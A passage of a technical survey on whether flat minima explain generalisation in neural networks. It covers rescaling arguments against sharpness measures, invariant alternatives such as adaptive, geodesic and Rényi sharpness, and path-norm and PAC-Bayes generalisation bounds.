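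Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examined three kinds of definition:

- the volume of the connected region around the minimiser in which the loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above its value there
- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues
- the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the minimiser, divided by one plus the loss at the minimiser

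In the one-example problem with loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minimisers and compute the same function.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the region with loss below 0.005 | infinite | infinite |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, $u^2 + v^2$ | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The low-loss region has infinite area because it follows the whole solution curve. It lies between the curves $uv = 0.9$ and $uv = 1.1$, so its height at $u$ is $0.2/u$. Its area between $u = 1$ and $u = 10$ is $0.2\ln 10 \approx 0.46$, and each further factor of ten in $u$ adds the same amount.

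Dinh and colleagues prove the same for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. They take a small box of low-loss weights around the minimiser and rescale it. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, some rescalings make the volume of the box as large as we like. If the numbers are equal, the volume stays the same, but there are infinitely many rescaled boxes that don't overlap. Every such minimiser is therefore infinitely flat, so we can't use volume to distinguish between them.

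For the Hessian, suppose we rescale every hidden unit by $c$. The new Hessian is

$$D\,\nabla^2 L(w)\,D,$$

where $D$ is diagonal, with $1/c$ for each incoming weight and $c$ for each outgoing weight. If the Hessian at the minimiser isn't zero, at least one of its diagonal entries is positive. Suppose this entry is $\gamma$ and belongs to an incoming weight. It becomes $\gamma/c^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit too, and so does the trace. If the entry belongs to an outgoing weight, a large $c$ has the same effect.

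Rescaling can sharpen most of the directions that aren't already flat, so calling a minimiser flat if it is sharp in only a few directions doesn't avoid the problem. For example, the 784–100–10 network without biases has 1,000 weights in its smaller layer. If its Hessian has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues at a minimiser, Dinh and colleagues' theorem gives an equivalent network in which at least $r - 1{,}000$ eigenvalues exceed any number we choose.

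In the argument about the ball, we shrink the incoming weights of the hidden layer until their norm equals the radius of the ball. The ball then contains a point where all these weights are zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best constant prediction. In the example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 10) contains (0, 10), where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar argument against a variant by Keskar and co-authors that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

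### What the argument leaves open

Equivalent networks have the same test error, so a measure that gives 2 for one and 100.01 for the other can't determine generalisation by itself. The problem also affects comparisons between different functions, because we can rescale the minimiser that generalises better until it is the sharper of the two.

But rescaling can't make a minimiser arbitrarily flat by the Hessian measures. On the curve $uv = 1$, the largest eigenvalue is never below 2, and with a target of 6 instead of 1, it is never below 12. Rescaling can therefore make any flat minimiser sharp, but it can't always make a sharp one flat. This means good generalisation doesn't require flatness, though flatness might still be enough for it. Wen and co-authors showed in 2023 that flatness is enough in some settings, but that in others some of the flattest models generalise badly.

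The argument also doesn't show that trained networks sit at extreme points of their orbits. Dinh and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, the minimisers that generalised well tended to be flatter. Training restricts where a network can end up. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't settle at (10, 0.1) because the curvature there is too large. So raw sharpness could still correlate with generalisation among networks trained in similar ways, but the correlation would depend on the training method and might disappear with a different one.

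Dinh and colleagues' second argument is that flatness depends on the choice of coordinates. The loss $\frac12(u-1)^2$ has a curvature of 1 at its minimum. If we write $u = s^3$ and train $s$ instead, the curvature at the same solution is 9. A suitable change of coordinates can make one minimum either flatter or sharper than another. This objection is broader than the one from rescaling but easier to answer, because training takes place in particular coordinates and we can insist on measuring flatness in those. Fixing the coordinates doesn't answer the rescaling objection, since (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are points in the same coordinates.

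### Scaling each perturbation by its weight

At (10, 0.1), a ball of radius 0.1 lets $u$ change by only 1% but lets $v$ change by 100%. Kwon and co-authors proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, which limits the relative changes instead. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, study several versions of it. Leaving out an average over small batches of training examples, the worst-case version is

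$$S^\rho(w) = \max_{\|\delta / |w|\| \le \rho} L(w + \delta) - L(w),$$

where the division is entry by entry.

This is rescaling-invariant because the allowed perturbations of a network match those of its rescaled copy one to one, with the same loss. A rescaling multiplies each weight by some positive number. If we multiply each entry of $\delta$ by the same number as its weight, the relative changes stay the same, so the new $\delta$ still satisfies the constraint. Adding it to the rescaled weights gives a rescaled copy of the original perturbed network, which has the same loss.

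In the example, relative changes of $a$ and $b$ turn the output into $(1+a)(1+b)$, whatever $u$ and $v$ are. For a small radius with the Euclidean norm, adaptive sharpness at a minimiser is $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after we multiply each entry by the sizes of its two weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u^2v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2v^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

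The eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at every point of the curve, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are now equally sharp. This also fixes the argument about precision, because relative changes correspond to significant digits, and equivalent networks need the same number of them.

Adaptive sharpness does not change under any symmetry that only multiplies weights by positive numbers, such as scaling the weights before a batch normalisation layer. It is also approximately unchanged by rescaling GELU units. However, it still depends on the overall scale of the output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its output layer drives both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Tsuzuku and co-authors suggested in 2020 dividing the scores by their standard deviation to prevent this.

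Because adaptive sharpness scales by the weights, it can also change under a symmetry that leaves the ordinary Hessian unchanged. Adding the same vector to every softmax output's incoming weights doesn't change the network's predictions, but it can make the weights much larger, which increases adaptive sharpness.

Petzka and co-authors' relative flatness (2021) combines the curvature of a single layer with the size of its weights. For the last layer and one training example, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes it as

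$$\kappa = \|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top P W),$$

where $h$ contains the values of the last hidden layer, $W$ contains the output weights, and the matrix $P$ depends only on the predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every output's weights doesn't change $\kappa$. Nor does rescaling the whole last hidden layer by one factor, but rescaling its units separately does. Suppose there are two hidden units, each with a value of 1 and each contributing 1 to the trace, so that $\kappa = 2 \times 2 = 4$. Rescaling the first unit by 10 raises $\|h\|^2$ to 101 and lowers the trace to 1.01, so $\kappa$ rises to about 102.

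People often replace $\kappa$ with an upper bound that is easier to compute, $\|W\|^2\|h\|^2(1 - \|p\|^2)$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. Opazo shows that, unlike $\kappa$, this bound can change when the same vector is added to every class's weights. For example, a common convention sets one class's weights to zero by subtracting them from every class. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but the bound, averaged over the choice of class, is twice as large as it is for weights that average to zero across classes. Han and co-authors used the bound as a training penalty in 2025 to test whether flatness causes generalisation. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, Opazo found that the penalty pushed equivalent models towards different predictions when the added vectors were large. Subtracting the average of the weights across classes first fixed this.

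### Fisher information and quotient spaces

Other measures compare the curvature of the loss with how quickly the network's predictions change. The Fisher information matrix $G$ describes the second of these. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{-1}\,\nabla^2 L\big).$$

Any smooth change of weights that preserves the function affects $G$ and the Hessian in the same way at a minimiser, so the effects cancel. But the definition requires $G$ to have an inverse. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so $G$ is zero along the orbit and has no inverse. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes the same degeneracy along the symmetry directions of transformers.

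We could leave out the directions in which $G$ is zero, but in the one-example problem the measure would then only count the directions that aren't flat. If we treat the squared error as Gaussian noise of variance 1, $G$ equals the Hessian at every minimiser, so the measure is 1 everywhere on the curve $uv = 1$. It would still be 1 if the target were 6.

Ahmed and colleagues' experiments use only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and add a small constant to those of $G$ to avoid dividing by zero. The ratios of diagonal entries would be rescaling-invariant without the constant, but with a constant of 0.01 the measure falls from 1.98 at (1, 1) to 1.50 at (10, 0.1). Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant. They report that their measure tracked generalisation in ways that the trace of the Hessian did not. Their evidence comes from small networks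 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, three batch sizes and four learning rates, which is a small range of models for a general claim about flatness.

We can also measure curvature in the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. Rangamani and co-authors did this for rescaling in 2019, using the largest eigenvalue. The quotient removes the symmetry, but we still have to choose how to measure distance. In the one-unit example the only remaining coordinate is $m = uv$, and for a target $t$ the loss is $\frac12(m - t)^2$. With ordinary distances in $m$, the curvature at the solution is 1 for every target. If we measure distance by relative changes to $u$ and $v$, the curvature is $2t^2$, which agrees with adaptive sharpness. Both measures are rescaling-invariant, but only the second increases with the size of the output.

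Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, explains why flatness in a quotient space might help generalisation. The first layer receives an input $x$ only through the product $W_1x$, so a small change to $W_1$ can have the same effect as a small change to $x$. In the one-unit network, for positive $x$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = uv = \frac{u}{x}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}.$$

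If the output barely responds to changes in the weights, it also barely responds to changes in the input, unless $u/x$ is large. Miyagawa proves a general version for networks that fit their training data exactly under squared error. The trace of the Hessian in the quotient space bounds the output's average squared sensitivity to the inputs, up to a constant that includes the size of the first layer. If new examples tend to lie close to training examples, low sensitivity bounds the error on them.

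Miyagawa also studies a version of SGD that moves in the quotient space, and proves that if it is stable at a solution with step size $\eta$ and batch size $B$, this trace is at most $2B/\eta$. In a test on a network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, 11 of 27 combinations of step size and batch size were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound. But ordinary SGD isn't rescaling-invariant, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why it would find flat solutions.

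### Measures for transformers

Adaptive sharpness doesn't account for the matrix symmetry of attention layers. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) suggests that this is why sharpness had predicted generalisation so poorly in transformers.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, each with two adjustable entries, produce the output $q \cdot k$, and the loss is $\frac12(q \cdot k - 1)^2$. The matrix symmetry makes all pairs with $q \cdot k = 1$ equivalent. For a small radius, adaptive sharpness is proportional to $2(q_1^2k_1^2 + q_2^2k_2^2)$:

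| $q$ | $k$ | Output | Adaptive sharpness, without the factor $\rho^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 10) | (1, −1) | 1 | 442 |

The argument of Dinh and colleagues therefore applies to adaptive sharpness as soon as a network contains attention.

Da Silva and colleagues replace it with geodesic sharpness, the worst rise in loss over a ball in the quotient space. A straight line in weight space generally doesn't correspond to a shortest path in the quotient space, so they perturb the weights along curves that do, called geodesics. Geodesics are hard to compute exactly, so in practice they are approximated. The simplest approximation treats them as straight lines and gives existing adaptive measures. Da Silva and colleagues found that the next terms, which account for the bending, were crucial for recovering a correlation with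 generalisation.

The table shows which changes to the weights leave each measure the same.

| Measure | One factor for a whole layer | A separate factor for each hidden unit | An invertible matrix in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalue, or worst loss in a ball | no | no | no |
| Adaptive sharpness | yes | yes | no |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | yes | not in the last hidden layer | yes |
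| Fisher-based sharpness, if the inverse existed | yes | yes | yes |
| Geodesic sharpness | yes | yes | yes |

Da Silva and colleagues report strong correlations between geodesic sharpness and generalisation in large vision transformers and language models, stronger than any they knew of from earlier work. These correlations support the flat-minima claim only if the sharper models generalise worse.

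### Sharpness as a predictor up to 2023

Early tests of adaptive sharpness were encouraging, but they used small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues extended them to transformers and larger datasets. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of models. The correlation is 1 if the sharper model in every pair has the higher test error, and −1 if it always has the lower one.

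| Models | Training | Correlation of adaptive sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | from scratch on ImageNet | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models | fine-tuned on ImageNet (one left as it was) | not useful on ImageNet, negative on altered versions of it |
| 50 BERT language models | fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of sentence meaning | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks | from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores |
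| Small vision transformers | from scratch on CIFAR-10 | no strong positive correlation, and −0.68 without normalised scores |

The BERT models differed only in their random seeds, but their error rates on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. Even with this wide a range, sharpness couldn't separate the good models from the bad ones.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but not across all the ResNets. Sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, especially among ResNets with the same augmentation. A high learning rate often helps when training from scratch but can hurt when fine-tuning, so a measure that mostly reflects the learning rate can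 correlate with test error in either direction.

They also tested a weaker claim, that the flattest models generalise well even if sharp ones sometimes do too. Rescaling doesn't refute this claim, but their experiments didn't support it.

Part of the difficulty is that many measures are invariant to rescaling, and they can disagree. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With one choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 1, 1) are therefore sharper than (2, 0, 0) by the average-case measure but flatter by the worst-case one. When most of the true coefficients are zero, the average-case measure predicts generalisation better, and in 200 such models its correlation with test loss was about 0.8.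 But choosing that measure required knowing what kind of solution would generalise, and nobody knows this for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

### Rényi sharpness

The most favourable recent results are for a measure that ignores the size of the curvature altogether. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the evenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters more. They take the Hessian of a single layer, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get proportions $p_i$, and define

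$$\text{Rényi sharpness} = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when only one is nonzero.

Multiplying a whole layer by one number multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi sharpness is invariant in this case, but rescaling single units can still change it. One example is the network $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ trained on $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, both with target 1. Its first layer has two equal eigenvalues, so with $\alpha = 2$ the Rényi sharpness is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Rescaling the first unit by 10 makes its eigenvalue 100 times smaller and raises the Rényi sharpness to about −0.02. The network still computes the same function, so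 the original objection applies to Rényi sharpness too.

Zhang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset: ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ResNets on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet on Tiny ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and weight decay. They also measured the same 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models as Andriushchenko and colleagues. They report that in every case the measure correlated strongly with the generalisation gap, and more strongly than adaptive sharpness, the trace of the Hessian or the Fisher–Rao norm did.

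These results are less decisive than they sound. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried about 30 values of $\alpha$ and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They similarly chose the radius for adaptive sharpness from 13 values, but Rényi sharpness had more chances to fit by luck, especially as they also computed it separately for each layer. However, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ worked well across tasks, and their rule for whether $\alpha$ should be above or below 1, based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They also predicted the gap between test and training loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had mainly used test error. The two can differ, because a model with a high training loss can have a small gap and still make many mistakes.

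The measure has weaker support from theory than from the correlations. Zhang and colleagues start from generalisation bounds that contain the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, and replace that logarithm with Rényi sharpness plus a trace term that they treat as constant. When they measured the logarithm directly, for all the weights together, its correlation with the generalisation gap was negative in all six settings, from −0.20 to −0.61, whereas the bounds suggest a positive correlation.

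Training methods that look for flat minimisers improve accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short way uphill, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. Zhang and colleagues compared SGD, SAM, adaptive SAM and their own version of SAM, which is based on Rényi sharpness. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average test accuracies over five runs were 72.60% with SGD, 74.86% with SAM, 75.20% with adaptive SAM and 75.71% with the Rényi version. The last two gains are small, and adaptive SAM did slightly worse than plain SAM for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The Rényi version moves the weights along the gradient as SAM does, but by a different distance, so its advantage could come from a better step length rather than more even eigenvalues.

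## What do capacity bounds guarantee for trained networks?

Capacity bounds guarantee very little for networks trained in the ordinary way. Even the best path-norm bounds are too weak to be useful for realistic image classifiers. PAC-Bayes bounds are stronger, but they apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights, and rescaling the weights can make the bounds much weaker unless we correct for it.

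### Fitting random labels

A generalisation bound is a theorem of the form

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \text{complexity term},$$

which holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. Unlike a correlation between sharpness and test error, it doesn't depend on which models we compare. But it may be vacuous, meaning too weak to tell us anything, like a guarantee that the error rate is at most 300%.

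The complexity term often comes from the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions $F$. If a coin toss gives each of the $n$ training inputs a random label $\varepsilon_i$ of 1 or −1, this is

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \max_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i f(x_i),$$

where the maximum selects the function that best matches the coin tosses. If the class can reproduce every pattern of labels, the complexity is at least 1. For the functions $f(x) = wx$ with $|w| \le r$ and inputs of size 1, it is only about $0.8r/\sqrt n$, or $0.08r$ for 100 examples.

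Suppose a classifier has one output, whose sign is its answer, and choose a margin $\gamma > 0$ in advance. A training example gets a penalty of 1 if the sign is wrong, 0 if the sign is right and the output's size is at least $\gamma$, and something in between otherwise. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{average penalty} + \frac{2}{\gamma}R_n(F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

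The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it also holds for whichever one training produces. This is called uniform convergence.

### Path-norm bounds

In 2015 Neyshabur and colleagues bounded the complexity of one-output ReLU networks of depth $d$ with an $\ell_1$ path norm of at most $r$. If there are $D$ inputs, none larger than $B$ in absolute value, the complexity is at most

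$$2^d\, r B \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2D)}{n}}.$$

The width of the network doesn't appear.

The first step of the proof uses rescaling. A limit on the path norm doesn't limit any single weight, because a unit can have very large incoming weights if its outgoing weights are very small. But we can normalise every hidden unit, as in the proof of Lemma 4.1, so that its incoming weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and the weights into the output have a norm of at most $r$.

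For a layered network, the proof can now remove one layer at a time. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and it matches the coin tosses best when all the weight is on the one unit that matches them best. This contributes a factor of $r$. Removing that unit's ReLU contributes at most a factor of 2. The unit's input is again a weighted sum, this time with norm 1, so each further layer contributes at most another factor of 2.

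In 2018 Golowich and co-authors found a way to avoid multiplying these factors. Let $Z$ be the best match with the coin tosses before dividing by $n$. They bounded the average of $\exp(\lambda Z)$ instead of the average of $Z$. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the factor is now outside the exponential, so taking the logarithm turns $2^{d-1}$ into $(d-1)\ln 2$. For every $\lambda > 0$, the average of $Z$ is at most

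$$\frac{(d-1)\ln 2 + \ln(2D)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda r^2B^2n}{2}.$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ and dividing by $n$ gives a complexity of at most

$$rB\sqrt{\frac{2\,[(d-1)\ln 2 + \ln(2D)]}{n}}.$$

| Year | Networks covered | Measure of size | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | one output, no biases | path norm | $2^d$ |
| 2018 | fully connected layers, one output, no biases | product of layer norms | $\sqrt d$ |
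| 2019 | fully connected layers, one output, no biases | path norm | $\sqrt d$ |
| 2023 | skip connections, biases, pooling, several outputs | path norm | $\sqrt d$ |

Barron and Klusowski proved the 2019 result, and Gonon and colleagues proved the 2023 result. A network with skip connections has no clear layers to remove, so Gonon and colleagues remove its units, treating ReLU, pooling and linear units as separate groups. For ResNet-18, which has depth 18, their factor for depth, pooling and the numbers of inputs and outputs is about 9, compared with $2^{18} = 262{,}144$.

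The 2018 bound is looser when a network is unbalanced, because the product of layer norms can then exceed the path norm. In the earlier two-unit example, rescaling one unit by 10 would more than triple the bound. But the bound applies to the function the network computes, so we may normalise every hidden unit before evaluating the bound. This turns the 2018 bound into the 2019 one.

The path norm can still grow exponentially with the depth $d$. If the weights into each unit have an $\ell_1$ norm of $\mu$, the path norm can be as large as $\mu^d$. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if we limit only $\mu$, the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with depth, at least as fast as $\mu^{d/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

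### The bounds on MNIST and ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, evaluated the 2015 bound on a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about 0.093 times the ratio of the path norm to the margin. The bound is therefore vacuous unless the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin.

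With the usual random initialisation, the path norm is nearly 400 before training starts. Dziugaite and Roy therefore made the initial weights 400 times smaller, but the bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch, before the network did noticeably better than chance on its training data. This happened even though they chose the margin afterwards to minimise the bound, which a strictly valid bound wouldn't allow. Adding a penalty on the path norm made the bound non-vacuous only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20% or 30%. Even then, the guarantee was no better than the 50% error rate of guessing. The exponential factor in the bound is only 4 at this depth, so it doesn't explain these results.

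Gonon and colleagues carried out the first test on networks that people use in practice. With 1.27 million ImageNet training images and the cross-entropy loss, their complexity term for ResNet-18 is about 0.12 times the $\ell_1$ path norm. The training loss is typically between 1 and 2, so the bound is informative only if the path norm is at most about 10. The path norm of a standard trained ResNet-18 was $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For four deeper ResNets, it was too large for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which go up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A bound on the error rate is informative only if the path norm divided by the margin is at most about 10, and no choice of margin achieved this.

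Gonon and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained ResNet-18. After 19 rounds the path norm had fallen to about $10^{17}$, which is still too large for an informative bound. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original, so good performance doesn't require a path norm as large as the original's. It is still unknown whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce a network with both good accuracy and an informative bound. For networks with one hidden layer, *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the test error when training minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the path norm, if the function to be learned is smooth enough.

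### Why the path norm is so large

The bound allows for the worst case, in which every input activates every path and all contributions have the same sign. Gonon and colleagues note that this can happen, so a tighter bound needs more information about the network than its path norm.

In a trained network, most paths are inactive on any given image. If a path passes through 17 ReLUs, each on for half the images independently of the others, the path is active on one image in 131,072. That would account for about five of the 29 excess orders of magnitude. Max-pooling can add another factor of nine, because each of ResNet-18's pooling patches contains nine values.

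Cancellation between positive and negative products probably matters more. With the roughly $10^{53}$ paths counted in *Path-conditioned training*, the average path product is about $10^{-23}$ in absolute value. The path norm is huge because it adds up the absolute values of all these products, so none of them cancel. If the products' signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum would typically be about as large as the $\ell_2$ path norm, which Gonon and colleagues measured at 250.

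Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that use the $\ell_2$ path norm, but such bounds would also have to depend on width or another property of the network. If we replace a hidden unit with $H$ copies and divide their outgoing weights by $H$, the function and the $\ell_1$ path norm stay the same, but the unit's contribution to the $\ell_2$ path norm falls by a factor of $\sqrt H$. With enough copies, any function can have an $\ell_2$ path norm as close to zero as we like. Neyshabur and colleagues used the same trick to show that limits on norms like this one can't control capacity if the width is unlimited.

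### PAC-Bayes bounds and the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction. The distribution of these weights, $Q$, is called the posterior, and is usually a Gaussian centred on or near the trained weights. We also need a prior, $P$, which we must choose before seeing the training data. The complexity term depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

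$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\Big],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if $Q$ often picks weights that are very unlikely under $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\text{test error of } Q \;\le\; \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

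Flatness can help here because $Q$ can spread out around a flat minimiser without raising the training error much, and a broad $Q$ is often closer to $P$ than a narrow one.

Dziugaite and Roy started from networks trained with SGD and adjusted the centre and spread of $Q$ to minimise a bound of this kind. They tested six architectures, with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, on their two-class version of MNIST. A slightly tighter version of the bound guaranteed test errors of at most 16% to 22%. The randomised networks' actual test errors were about 3%, so the bounds were loose, but they were the first non-vacuous ones computed for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The bound was correctly vacuous for a network trained on random labels.

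Rescaling can make the KL term arbitrarily large. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show this for the one-unit network $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$. Let $P$ be a Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1 for each weight, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian centred at $(u, v)$ with variances $u^2$ and $v^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = u^2 + v^2 - 1 - \ln|uv|.$$

At (2, 3) this is 10.2, and at (20, 0.3) it is 397. The two posteriors make the same random predictions, because rescaling every draw from the first by 10 gives the second. Yet with 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound limits the gap to 0.10 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

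Dziugaite and Roy already knew that symmetries inflate the KL term. They calculated that averaging over a finite set of symmetries, such as permutations, can reduce the term by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, and judged that using enough of them would be impractical. Instead, they centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which gave much better bounds. Training is unlikely to undo the initial ordering and scaling of the units, so the trained weights should be much closer to the initial weights than to zero.

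### Choosing the best rescaling

Rouchouse and colleagues reduce the KL term by using the symmetry directly. Let $\psi(w)$ contain the path products and the signs of the weights, which together determine the function and don't change under rescaling. Write $\psi Q$ for the distribution of $\psi(w)$ when $w$ comes from $Q$. They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fixed}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),$$

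and that any of the four terms gives a valid bound. For $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{fixed}}$, we rescale $P$ and $Q$ by whatever factors make their divergence smallest. For $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}$, the factors can also be random and depend on the weights drawn. The first inequality follows from the data processing inequality, which states that discarding information, here the position on the orbit, never increases the KL divergence between two distributions.

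The smallest term is impractical to compute, even if $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussian. Products of Gaussian weights aren't Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so their products aren't independent. The second term is also impractical to compute because it requires searching over all the ways the factors could depend on the weights.

The third term is easy to compute. Rescaling $P$ after seeing the data might seem to break the rule that the prior must be fixed in advance. But it gives the same KL divergence as rescaling $Q$ by the inverse factors, and $Q$ is allowed to depend on the data. So it is enough to rescale $Q$. If $P$ is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and $z_h = \ln\lambda_h$ is the logarithm of a hidden unit's factor (with $z = 0$ for inputs and outputs), the KL term is, up to a constant,

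$$\sum_{a \to b}\Big[\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[w(a \to b)^2]}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{2(z_b - z_a)} - (z_b - z_a)\Big].$$

This is a strictly convex function of the $z_h$, so it has only one minimum. The algorithm adjusts one hidden unit at a time by solving a quadratic equation, and Rouchouse and colleagues prove that it converges to the minimum. If every hidden unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights, the linear terms cancel, and the algorithm minimises the average sum of squared weights, much like equi-normalisation. In the one-unit example, the minimum is at $u = v = \sqrt 6$, where the KL term is 9.2.

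Rouchouse and colleagues tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically reduced the KL term to about a quarter of its size and the bound to about half, as expected if the complexity term grows like the square root of the KL term. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. However, all the experiments used priors centred at zero, and Dziugaite and Roy had found that these give much worse bounds than priors centred on the initial weights. The convergence theorem also assumes a prior centred at zero, so it is unclear how much rescaling would improve bounds that use the better prior.

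Earlier papers made PAC-Bayes bounds invariant in other ways. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) rescales the prior and the posterior together, which leaves their KL divergence unchanged. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) uses a prior and posterior that separate the scale of the weights from their connectivity.

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$*, need no separate prior. They measure how much the distribution of trained weights depends on the training set, and prove that this measure is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that doesn't depend on the data. If an algorithm learned the same function from every training set but rescaled the weights by a factor that depended on the set, the measure would still be positive,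 although the function revealed nothing about the data. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some versions that use only the network's losses were close to the actual generalisation gap. These values are estimates rather than guarantees, and computing them requires training the network many times on different selections of examples.

### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian model comparison has the same problem. The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior. People use it to choose between architectures, and to choose the prior's precision $\lambda$, which is one divided by its variance. The exact evidence is impossible to compute for a large network, so they often use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights. For a network with $S$ parameters, the logarithm of the evidence is then, up to a constant,

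$$\ln p(\text{data}\,|\,w) - \tfrac12\ln\det(C + \lambda I) + \tfrac{S}{2}\ln\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $C$ approximates the curvature of the loss. Rescaling leaves the first and third terms alone but changes the other two.

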